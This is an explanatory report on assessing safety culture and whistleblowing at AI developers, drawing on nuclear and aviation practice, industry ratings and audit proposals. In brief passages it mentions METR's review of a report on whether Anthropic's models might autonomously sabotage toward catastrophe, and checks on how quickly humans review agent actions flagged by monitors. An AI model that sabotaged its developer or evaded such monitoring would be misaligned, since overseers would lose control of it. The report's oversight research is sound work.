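
| Sign of a healthy risk culture | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
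| --- | --- |
| Senior leaders explain clearly how the company manages systemic risk | What staff remember being told |
| Staff can question and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Decisions that somebody challenged, and what happened next |
| Risk staff are independent and have no incentive to understate or overstate a risk | Reporting lines and bonus terms |
| Surveys confirm that staff know about the risks and where to raise concerns | The questions, the response rate and the results |
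| Staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | A log of reports, including those still open |
| Workers hear about the whistleblower policy every year, and the public can read it | The policy and the notices to staff |
| Nobody suffers for reporting a systemic risk to the authorities in good faith | The later careers of people who reported one |

Without the company's help, an outsider can check little of this apart from the published policy.

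The institute's summary mentions surveys only as a way to check awareness. An awareness survey would miss employees who know where to report a concern but think it unsafe or pointless to do so. The FAA's questionnaire, by contrast, includes a question about whether employees feel comfortable reporting a concern to their manager. A developer could add a few such questions with little extra work.

Other parts of the Code cover the structures that Hopkins considers more important than attitudes. A board committee or similar body should oversee systemic risk, and executives such as the head of research should manage it from day to day. Another executive, not directly involved in the business that creates the risk, should monitor their work. Internal or external auditors should check whether these arrangements are adequate. Companies also have to give these people enough staff, money, information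 and computing power.

Companies that sign the Code must show their unredacted safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. The publication rule does not mention staff surveys, so a company could run one every year without anyone outside learning the results. The Commission has been able to request information and enforce the rules since August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

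Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. When the Code came out, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI expressed support, while Meta said it would not sign. Meta must still obey the Act but can do so in other ways. CSET describes the cultural practices in the Code as examples, so even a signatory has some freedom in how it meets the measure.

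The Code leaves in place a 2019 EU directive that protects whistleblowers in general. The experts who led the drafting thought the existing legal protection was too limited and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for reports about AI, with anonymous communication, deadlines for replies and clear rules on trade secrets. An engineer can hardly report a dangerous model without revealing something confidential, so uncertainty about trade secrets alone could stop people from reporting.

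### What developers promise in writing

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a number of AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 that had appeared. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They took their criteria from a model of risk management that Siméon Campos and colleagues had built from practices in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. Three people worked on both the model and the scoring.

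The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, using a seven-step scale from 0 to 100%. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on governance, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed everything. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with a score. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

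Three of the criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" rewards language that shows a strong commitment to managing risk. "Risk culture" covers habits such as training and safety drills. A framework needs clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to let staff report breaches to score well for "speak-up culture".

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
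| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
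| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Anthropic received its 90% for fairly specific promises. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it, and can take complaints about that officer's conduct to the board. Anthropic also promised to protect people who report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly.

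Some of the other scores are based on much less evidence. xAI got 50% for risk culture because it mentions surveying employees, but the survey would cover their views on future developments in AI, such as gains in capability and benchmark results, and not how their managers treat safety. Anthropic's 50% on the same criterion was based on compulsory training in information security. NVIDIA's 75% is better supported, since the company describes safety drills and interviews in which engineering teams discuss early signs of risk.

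The criterion for tone is the easiest to satisfy. xAI scored 50% on it partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". Boeing made similar statements, but the panel that reviewed the company could not find evidence to support them.

SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check their published reasoning for favouritism, but it would have been better to have an outsider score G42.

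The three culture criteria together determine only 2.5% of a company's total. If xAI had promised nothing about speaking up, its total of 16% would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how a company scored on culture from its overall rank.

#### Who can stop a release

The other governance scores better indicate what would happen to a concern after somebody raised it. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. No framework clearly described a central team that coordinates all work on risk. As with the culture scores, a zero means the framework does not mention the arrangement, so the company may still have it.

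OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train and release models and oversees how the company carries out its framework. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make the decisions or check them, and someone who does both would sometimes review their own work.

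Outside reviews have a similar gap. Anthropic committed to a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures rather than outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that the company's anonymous reporting channel exists without finding out whether anyone trusts it. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework.

#### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues did not check whether companies keep their promises, but they give xAI as an example of one that didn't. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They also scored whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could get credit for a reporting channel that sends every complaint to the manager it is about.

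A company can also do more than it commits to in its framework. OpenAI scored 25% for speak-up culture because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no commitment to protect people from retaliation. The researchers read only the frameworks, so anything OpenAI promises only in its separate Raising Concerns Policy did not count. Google DeepMind scored zero, but it describes its framework as an addition to Google's existing safety practices, and its employees may be covered by a Google-wide policy.

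Frameworks are also easy to rewrite. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the version it published that August omitted this commitment. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 version, which it replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer contains its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Assessors who rely on a framework should therefore record which version they used and compare it with earlier ones.

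The law may make written promises more reliable. California's SB 53, which also protects whistleblowers, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. A company that promised not to retaliate and then retaliated might be liable, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The drawback for assessors is that a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

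### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers how companies behave. The summer edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven AI researchers and governance experts read the evidence, chose their own weights for the indicators, and graded each area from A to F. The institute averaged their grades.

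Three of the four indicators for governance and accountability concern speaking up: whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and record with whistleblowers. The fourth is the company's structure and mandate. Anthropic got the best grade, a B. The French company Mistral, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and xAI all got an F.

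Much of the evidence came from public sources, but the institute also sent the companies a questionnaire with 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The answers are useful for learning what a policy contains, but they come from the company and not from a sample of its staff, and a company that punishes people for speaking up is unlikely to report this.

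Of the four companies that did not reply, three got an F and one got a D−. The panel may have had too little evidence to give them credit, or companies with little to show may have been less inclined to reply. Z.ai replied but also got an F.

Meta is the best example of why a company's record matters as well as its policy. The panel found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report something would probably pay more attention to how earlier critics had been treated than to the policy's wording. Meta had scored zero for speak-up culture in SaferAI's study because the company's framework did not cover the subject.

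The panel also criticised the three Chinese companies for having no clear whistleblowing channel, even though it knew of no incidents there. The criticism seems fair, because a company with nowhere to report concerns will have few reports on record, even if its staff have many concerns.

The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts agreed. An average of C could come from seven Cs, or from three As, three Fs and one C. The IAEA's SCART teams had to investigate when members' ratings differed widely, and readers of the index would benefit from knowing at least the range of grades. However, confidentiality may make it easier for an academic to give a failing grade to a company that funds research in the field.

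### Why xAI does well in one rating and fails the other

SaferAI gave xAI 75% for speak-up culture and 58% for culture as a whole, second only to Anthropic. But the institute's panel gave it an F for governance. Both ratings cover five companies, so one can check how much they disagree.

| Company | SaferAI: speak-up culture | SaferAI: all governance | Institute: governance and accountability | Answered the institute's questionnaire |
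| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 90% | 49% | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 25% | 35% | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 12% | C− | Yes |
| Meta | 0% | 15% | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | 75% | 16% | F | No |

Much of the conflict disappears when the two governance ratings are compared. SaferAI gave xAI 16% for governance, below the median of 20% for all 12 companies. More than a third of that score came from the culture criteria, without which xAI would have scored about 11%. xAI's framework mentions no executive risk officer, advisory committee or board committee on risk. An employee could apparently report a concern anonymously, but the framework does not identify anyone with the independence and authority to act on it.

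xAI received the 75% for a few sentences in which it wrote that staff could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, with protection from retaliation, and could warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI gave few details. The institute's experts judged a broader area, including xAI's structure and record, and had ten more months of evidence. They graded that area as a whole, so the F does not show what they thought of xAI's reporting culture.

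xAI was also the only one of the five that did not answer the questionnaire, and the grade does not reveal whether the panel found bad evidence or too little evidence. A fairer way to report this would be to give a grade and, separately, a statement of how much the graders had been able to find out.

The two ratings agree more closely about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SaferAI and the institute both point out that OpenAI's leaders can override or bypass its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release. These findings are more reliable than any of the culture scores because readers can check them against the companies' own documents. However, the findings may not be fully independent, since the institute grades safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI and the two probably share some of their approach.

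### Asking the staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has developed a survey with Coventry University for employees at six developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover what kinds of concern staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, which channels they know about and how their company handles reports. These topics are close to the speak-up climate that nuclear assessors study. The main part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The university's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

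Because AIWI works outside the companies, it can reach people who would not trust a survey from their employer. It doesn't record IP addresses, and it advises respondents to use a personal device on a private network. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI does not rank companies, so employees gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse than it is.

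Anonymity makes it hard to know who is answering. AIWI plans to keep out impostors by controlling how people reach the survey, asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and removing contradictory responses. It also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, although elsewhere it promises to collect no metadata. The two statements may be compatible, for example if AIWI records only timings that cannot identify anyone, but the people with most to fear are likely to read the privacy terms closely and may be put off.

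A more serious limitation is that employees choose whether to respond. Suppose 200 of a company's 2,000 employees (10%) are afraid to raise a concern.

| | Afraid staff who reply | Other staff who reply | Share of replies from afraid staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The survey attracts people with a grievance | 40 of 200 | 36 of 1,800 | 53% |
| Afraid staff also fear the survey | 2 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 2% |

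An open survey could make the same company appear to have a crisis or hardly any problem, depending on who responds. Unlike with the FAA's survey, nobody can calculate a response rate or check whether the respondents resemble the workforce. If many respondents don't name their employer, a result for "the industry" could also come mostly from one company.

For this reason, percentages would be the least useful results of such a survey, and descriptions of particular obstacles would be more useful. If 20 people independently say they don't know whether a confidentiality agreement allows them to contact a regulator, that obstacle exists, no matter how many of their colleagues have never thought about it. A company could remove it by sending all staff a short notice, without first finding out how common the worry is.

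### What insiders can establish

Current and former employees, and sometimes executives, also make public statements about how their companies treat safety. These statements can be strong evidence about what the speaker was in a position to know, but they are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because people who speak publicly may not be typical of their colleagues.

The Future of Life Institute describes an interviewer pressing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how Anthropic's system had been used, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. He was well placed to say what he knew and had little to gain from admitting ignorance. His answer suggests that Anthropic lacked the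 feedback that Leveson considers essential for enforcing a limit. It does not show how often the company lacks such feedback about other customers.

By contrast, Anthropic had earlier refused the US defence department's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Costly choices like this test whether safety is the "overriding priority" that INSAG describes. Both episodes are evidence about Anthropic's priorities, but two events that became news cannot show what usually happens there when a safety concern threatens a release date.

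Employees who speak publicly differ from those who don't. They may have seen something worse, care more about the subject, have savings to live on, or have fallen out with a manager. Others may keep quiet because they are content, or because they have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. So a lack of public critics at a company that enforces such agreements is not reassuring.

Counting critics is also misleading because it ignores company size. If one in 200 employees goes public at a company of 5,000, and one in 50 at a company of 500, the larger company will have 25 critics and the smaller one ten. The larger company will look worse in the news, although its employees are only a quarter as likely to speak out.

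An assessor can still learn a lot from one witness by asking what the person saw directly, when they left, and which documents or colleagues could confirm the account. The company's reply needs the same scrutiny. Its managers have better access to the records than a former employee, but also a stronger interest in the outcome, so a general denial is weaker evidence than a document.

An assessor can also use testimony to decide where to take a proper sample. Suppose a former engineer says that managers cut short the safety tests on one model to meet a launch date. The assessor can ask for the records of those tests and then examine ten other releases chosen at random. If managers cut tests short on a fifth of all releases, there is an 89% chance that the ten will include at least one of those releases.

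## Whether a nuclear-style assessment could work at an AI developer

People who agree on how to assess a nuclear power plant's safety culture may still disagree about whether the same methods would work at an AI developer. Supporters point out that the methods are used to study people and how they make decisions. Sceptics reply that AI developers have not had the decades that the nuclear industry has had to agree on what good practice is.

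### How the methods reached the railways

Interviewers can ask how a manager took bad news outside the nuclear industry too. The FAA has adapted the IAEA's ten traits for staff who certify aircraft, and European railways have also borrowed from the nuclear industry. Rolina's *From Nuclear Safety Culture to Railway Safety Culture* describes how the European Union Agency for Railways did this.

The agency wrote its own definition of safety culture instead of adopting the nuclear one. Its definition concerns how people make sense of a company's safety rules and what they then do, especially when goals compete. Rolina's main recommendation was to keep the nuclear practice of describing a culture before judging it. He also repeated a warning from a 2007 workshop of nuclear regulators that companies given a single score may try to raise the score instead of improving the culture.

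In 2017, organisations that manage railway tracks in 12 countries took part in a programme of week-long visits to one another to look for good practices. The programme shows that an industry can start exchanging reviewers before it has a common standard, but it isn't evidence that the exchange made railways safer, and Rolina gives no accident figures. The organisations mostly run separate national networks, so they had less reason to withhold information from one another than competing AI companies would.

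Much of the criticism of nuclear comparisons concerns proposals to copy things other than safety culture assessment. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found several recurring objections: AI is intangible software, it changes very fast, private companies lead its development, and there is no consensus on its risks. Intangibility is a serious problem for an inspector looking for a secret training run, but not for an assessor interviewing staff about a release they worked on. Private control is not unique to AI, since private companies also run nuclear plants. The speed of change and the disagreement about risk are harder to dismiss.

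### Proposals for AI developers

David Manheim used the IAEA's definition of safety culture in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites his paper in a review of proposals for AI treaties and also proposes its own treaty. Under that treaty, auditors would check governance as well as models and security, and government AI safety institutes could pause development.

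In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers prove they keep each major risk below a limit set by a regulator. For example, the limit could be 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. A developer's evidence could include its safety culture or high enough scores from independent assessors.

Nobody knows how to turn a culture score into a probability. Researchers have not established a score below which a culture is unhealthy, even in the nuclear industry. An assessment could still help a regulator decide how far to trust a developer's other evidence. For example, good safety test results are less trustworthy if the people who run the tests are afraid to report bad ones.

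*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing auditing systems in fields such as aviation, accounting and nuclear cybersecurity. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. This could require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. Private auditors could check governance under public supervision, because such audits are well established in other fields and usually involve less sensitive information.

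That division suits the audits they describe, which mainly examine documents. A culture assessor would also collect confidential accounts of who objected to a release and how managers responded. Stein and colleagues found more public involvement where information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify, so by their reasoning, assessments of culture may need more of it than audits of other parts of governance.

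#### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It calls for outside auditors to examine whole companies, including models that only staff use, and to state how confident they are in their conclusions. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, and the table gives the parts most relevant to culture. The costs and dates are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

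| Level | Length | What auditors learn from staff and records | Cost | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Key staff explain who reports to whom. Auditors rely heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Auditors read decision records and interview staff in several departments to compare practice with policy | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
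| 3. High | Several years | Auditors can examine any decision, interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety. They assess safety culture across departments | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several independent teams make short-notice inspections, and whistleblowers can earn rewards | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

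Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Only the third level includes a full culture assessment. Interviews at the second level could reveal what they call "a culture of corner-cutting", but a company could follow their near-term advice without ever having its culture assessed systematically.

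There seems to be little reason to wait. The third level is difficult mainly because auditors need complete access to models and a reliable account of all the computing power the company uses, and culture assessors need neither. IAEA teams spend two or three weeks at a nuclear plant, and a similar visit to an AI developer could take place alongside a first-level audit. The visit would not catch a company determined to deceive the assessors, but the first two levels are not designed to do that either.

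### What METR has been allowed to see

METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, has had some of the access that such audits require. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe.

Anthropic did much the same for its report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic then revised the report, and METR published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how they differed. Readers can therefore see how METR's opinion changed, which would not have been possible if the two organisations had settled everything in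 private.

An outside assessor with this access can disagree with the company. Anthropic argued in another 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR lists the non-public evidence it received, including the questions from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and states what information about exclusions from the report it did not review. It criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. Although the survey was used as evidence about automated research rather than safety culture, it illustrates why assessors need to see a company's questions as well as its results.

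The public sees less of the evidence than METR does. In November 2026, METR published an assessment, based partly on internal data, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they have to trust WANO's confidential reviews.

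METR has found a partial remedy. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the conclusions. A culture assessor could make the same kind of statement about a public summary.

These reviews test companies' claims about the risks from their models. A culture assessor would also need to choose which decisions to examine and which staff to interview, as the NRC does for its focus groups.

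### Nothing settled to compare with

AI developers have no agreed standard of good practice, and specialists still argue about how dangerous the models are. An assessor could therefore struggle to judge whether a week of testing was careful.

An assessor can begin with the standards a company has set for itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's practice with its own policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice. Suppose a company's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 on a certain test. A new model scores 64, and a week later managers raise the limit to 70. The assessor can ask what the managers learned in that week without knowing what the right limit is. But a company that set the limit at 90 from the start and kept to it would pass this check, so someone else has to judge whether the limits are adequate.

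Benchmarking is difficult because there are so few AI developers. In the study of 63 American nuclear plants, a correlation of −0.26 between survey scores and performance was statistically significant. With five AI developers, the correlation would have to be about −0.88 to reach significance. So researchers are unlikely to show soon that survey scores predict incidents at these companies.

Comparisons inside a company are more promising. Hospital surveys found much larger differences between work settings than between whole facilities. A large AI developer has enough teams for its managers to learn which ones are struggling, and they can also compare a team's results with its earlier ones. METR's pilot suggests that one assessor could cover several developers, which would at least mean that they all answered the same questions.

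The industry also lacks a long accident record to learn warning signs from. But major nuclear accidents are rare too, and assessors rely on smaller failures, some of which AI developers already have to study. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run for 11 months, until April 2026, on the platforms where people give feedback for training. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

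An assessor would want to know who could have noticed the lapse, whether anyone did, and what happened when they told someone. The assessor could learn something about the culture from the answers even if nobody misused the models. Anthropic's disclosure also counts in its favour. If assessors counted every reported lapse against a company, companies would report fewer of them.

### Whether staff could speak freely

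Some of the most important teams at an AI developer may have only a handful of members, so a survey result for one of them could expose individuals. Survey reports usually omit results for groups below a minimum size, such as the FAA's eight or the Baker panel's 15, but readers can sometimes work out a missing result from the others. Suppose a company reports that 210 of its 300 staff feel safe raising a concern, and gives the figures for every team except one of six people. If the other teams add up to 209 of 294, anyone can work out that only one person in the small team feels safe.

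The assessor therefore has to merge the small team with another before publishing anything. A survey can also disguise individual answers. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if tails. A "yes" then reveals little about the person who gave it. If 60% of all staff say yes to "I am afraid to raise a concern", about 20% are actually afraid. The standard error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents but 22 with 20, so the method works for a whole company but not for a small team. For small teams, interviews are better, as long as the assessor reports themes without attributing them to a team.

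Money may be a stronger reason for silence than fear of a manager. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or options. If a critical report lowers the company's value by 5%, an employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000. Former employees may still own shares, so they are not necessarily freer to talk.

Nuclear workers also depend on their employers, and staff at Davis-Besse gave unflattering answers even when their jobs depended on the restart. Shareholders have some interest in safety too, because a disaster could make their shares worthless, though much of the harm would fall on other people. The assessor can reduce bias in the answers by asking about events instead of opinions. Staff may answer "Do we take safety seriously?" out of loyalty, but the assessor can check their answers to "When did a test result last delay a release?" against the records. The company could also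 promise in writing that talking to the assessor will never affect anyone's shares.

### Secrecy, competition law and speed

Peer reviewers in the nuclear industry usually work for other operators. At an AI developer, they would work for direct competitors and might learn about its research methods, prices and release dates. The company would object, and competition authorities might too, since rivals who exchange plans can use that information to avoid competing.

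Brundage and colleagues point to how companies handle mergers. Before a deal closes, a "clean team" may study the other company's confidential information, but its members stay out of decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work in a similar way, using monitored computers on the AI developer's premises. These controls would be better at protecting documents than at preventing reviewers from using what they remember, so it would still be unwise to use a competitor's current employees.

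Former employees are an obvious alternative. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Someone who has been away for a year may know little about the latest training methods, but will probably still notice when nobody in a meeting is willing to question the launch date. Experienced reviewers from aviation or nuclear power, who have no stake in which AI company succeeds, could join them.

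Rapid change also makes findings go out of date. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 2,000 in a year while 100 of the original staff leave, only 45% of its employees will have been there for an assessment at the start of the year. Brundage and colleagues count culture among the parts of a company that change more slowly, and suggest a thorough review every six or 12 months, with extra reviews after events such as a major release or a serious incident. Survey results can go out of date sooner, as they did at the chemical plants that Bergman's team followed, so a company would also need short surveys between reviews.

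The fast pace of AI development helps assessors in one way, by giving them frequent chances to see what managers do when safety and a deadline conflict. An AI developer may make a dozen important release decisions in the time between two refuelling shutdowns at a nuclear plant.

### Companies that check themselves

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, doubt that AI companies can be relied on to check themselves. "Normalization of deviance" happens when people gradually accept a practice that breaks safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. The term comes from research on the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve, and the people who approved Challenger's final launch sincerely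 believed it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions at AI developers: pressure to release, false confidence from past success, and a division of labour that keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Independent oversight is also weak, because the companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results. They call this a "closed loop of industry self-assessment" and compare it to Boeing's role in certifying the 737 Max. They argue that a company could complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster.

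They want outside evaluators who do not need the developer's cooperation or money and can publish what they find. They model this on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of both the airlines and the FAA. Inside companies, they want managers to answer safety objections in writing, and they want a way to raise those objections that bypasses anyone under pressure to release.

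The self-assessment they criticise is mostly companies testing their own models against their own policies, whereas the IAEA's procedure studies a culture. But their argument applies to both, which is another reason for an AI developer studying its own culture to include outsiders in the team, as the IAEA advises.

Their evidence that AI companies are drifting is much weaker. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and did not look for organisations that faced the same pressures and avoided disaster. They acknowledge that safety researchers' resignations and repeated changes to safety policies could also be signs of a company that is learning. To tell the difference, they suggest checking whether policy changes follow new information about safety or moves by competitors. They would rely on published documents, but an assessor inside the company could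 also read the drafts and ask their writers what prompted each change.

### An imagined assessment

The following assessment is hypothetical. Company T has 1,200 employees and releases several AI models a year. The independent members of its board commission the assessment, choose the assessors and sign the contract, so executives cannot end the work early. The company still pays, so the fee is fixed in advance and the assessors cannot sell it any other services for two years.

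Eight assessors spend three weeks at the company. Three used to work at other AI developers and left at least a year ago, two are behavioural scientists, two have reviewed nuclear plants or airlines, and one is a statistician.

**Releases.** Company T made 24 major release decisions in the past 18 months, including those on staff-only models and postponed releases. The assessors pick the three with the highest stakes and draw five at random from the other 21. A draw this small can miss a rare problem. If managers had cut safety tests short on only two of those 21, the draw would have a 43% chance of including at least one of them. For each release, the assessors work out what the company knew on each date, who objected and what happened next.

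**Meetings.** The assessors sit in on two launch reviews, a planning meeting for safety tests, an incident review and a weekly meeting between the safety and product teams. They choose the dates and give a day's notice. Much of the discussion at Company T happens in writing, so they also use the company's own computers to read the message threads about the eight releases. People wrote those messages before they knew about the assessment.

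An outside contractor gives all staff a ten-minute survey. The assessors interview 24 randomly chosen employees, 16 people who worked on the sampled releases and ten who left in the past year. They ask each person about the last time somebody wanted to delay something, who could have stopped the most recent release, and what test result would have been bad enough to stop it. They also ask what the person thinks would happen to their job and shares if they took a concern to a regulator.

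The assessors use the company's records to count exceptions to the safety framework and hours when a safeguard was not running, and to note the age of every unresolved concern. Because AI agents do some of the company's work, the assessors also check how long it takes a person to look at an agent's action after the monitoring system flags it.

The evidence on one topic looks like this:

| Source | What the assessors found |
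| --- | --- |
| Survey | 88% of staff agreed that they could raise a safety concern |
| Release records | In three of the eight releases, the company announced a date before the safety tests were finished |
| Log of concerns | Staff raised 14 concerns before a date was public, and nine led to a change. They raised 11 afterwards, and one did |
| Interviews | "You can say anything you like until marketing has a date." |
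| Launch review | The chair asked whether anyone had concerns while already opening the next item on the agenda |

If the announcement made no difference, a gap this large in the log would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The late concerns might have been less serious, so two assessors reread all 25 with the dates removed and rate how serious each one is. They find no clear difference. The assessors conclude that managers welcome concerns until a public date makes them harder to act on, and that staff know this. The survey was accurate that people can raise concerns, but it had no question about whether raising them makes any difference.

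The company could announce dates only after the tests were finished, the sort of structural change Hopkins would favour. This would probably help more than training staff to speak up, which would be a poor remedy.

**Reporting.** The assessors report no figures for groups of fewer than ten and check that nobody can recover a smaller group's result by subtraction. They tell the company immediately about any safeguard that is not working. Executives have a week to correct factual errors but cannot change the conclusions. The board then receives the full report, and all staff receive the findings on the same day as the executives' response. The public gets a shorter version, in which the assessors state whether anything left out would change a reader's opinion.

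If preparation and analysis took as much time again, the eight assessors would work a combined 240 days. At $2,000 a day, this would cost $480,000, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of assurance.

### What could start now

A willing company could commission most of this assessment today. Its board can hire assessors and let them choose whom to interview and which releases to examine. Managers can start logging every objection to a release along with their reply, which takes little effort and would let a later assessor count the objections and replies. The company can add questions about speaking up to its next staff survey and publish the wording, the response rate and the results. It can also free current and former staff from any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that would stop them talking to the assessors.

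Other steps need an industry body. Companies that want to compare results have to agree on a questionnaire and on someone to hold the answers. They could also pay into a common fund that assigns assessors, so no assessor depends on pleasing one client. A pool of reviewers would need training, rules on confidential information and legal advice on what competitors may share. WANO and INPO do comparable work for nuclear operators, but the industry founded both after accidents frightened it into cooperating.

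An industry body still could not force a reluctant company to take part. That would require a law, as would protecting interviewees without relying on the employer to keep its word. When Rolina wrote, the railway agency was drafting European rules that would require every organisation to have a strategy for improving its safety culture using recognised methods, but would leave the details to the organisation. This approach would suit AI developers better than a fixed questionnaire, because nobody yet knows which questions work best there.

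Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To check a culture assessment, it could interview some of the same staff again and compare their accounts with the assessor's report.
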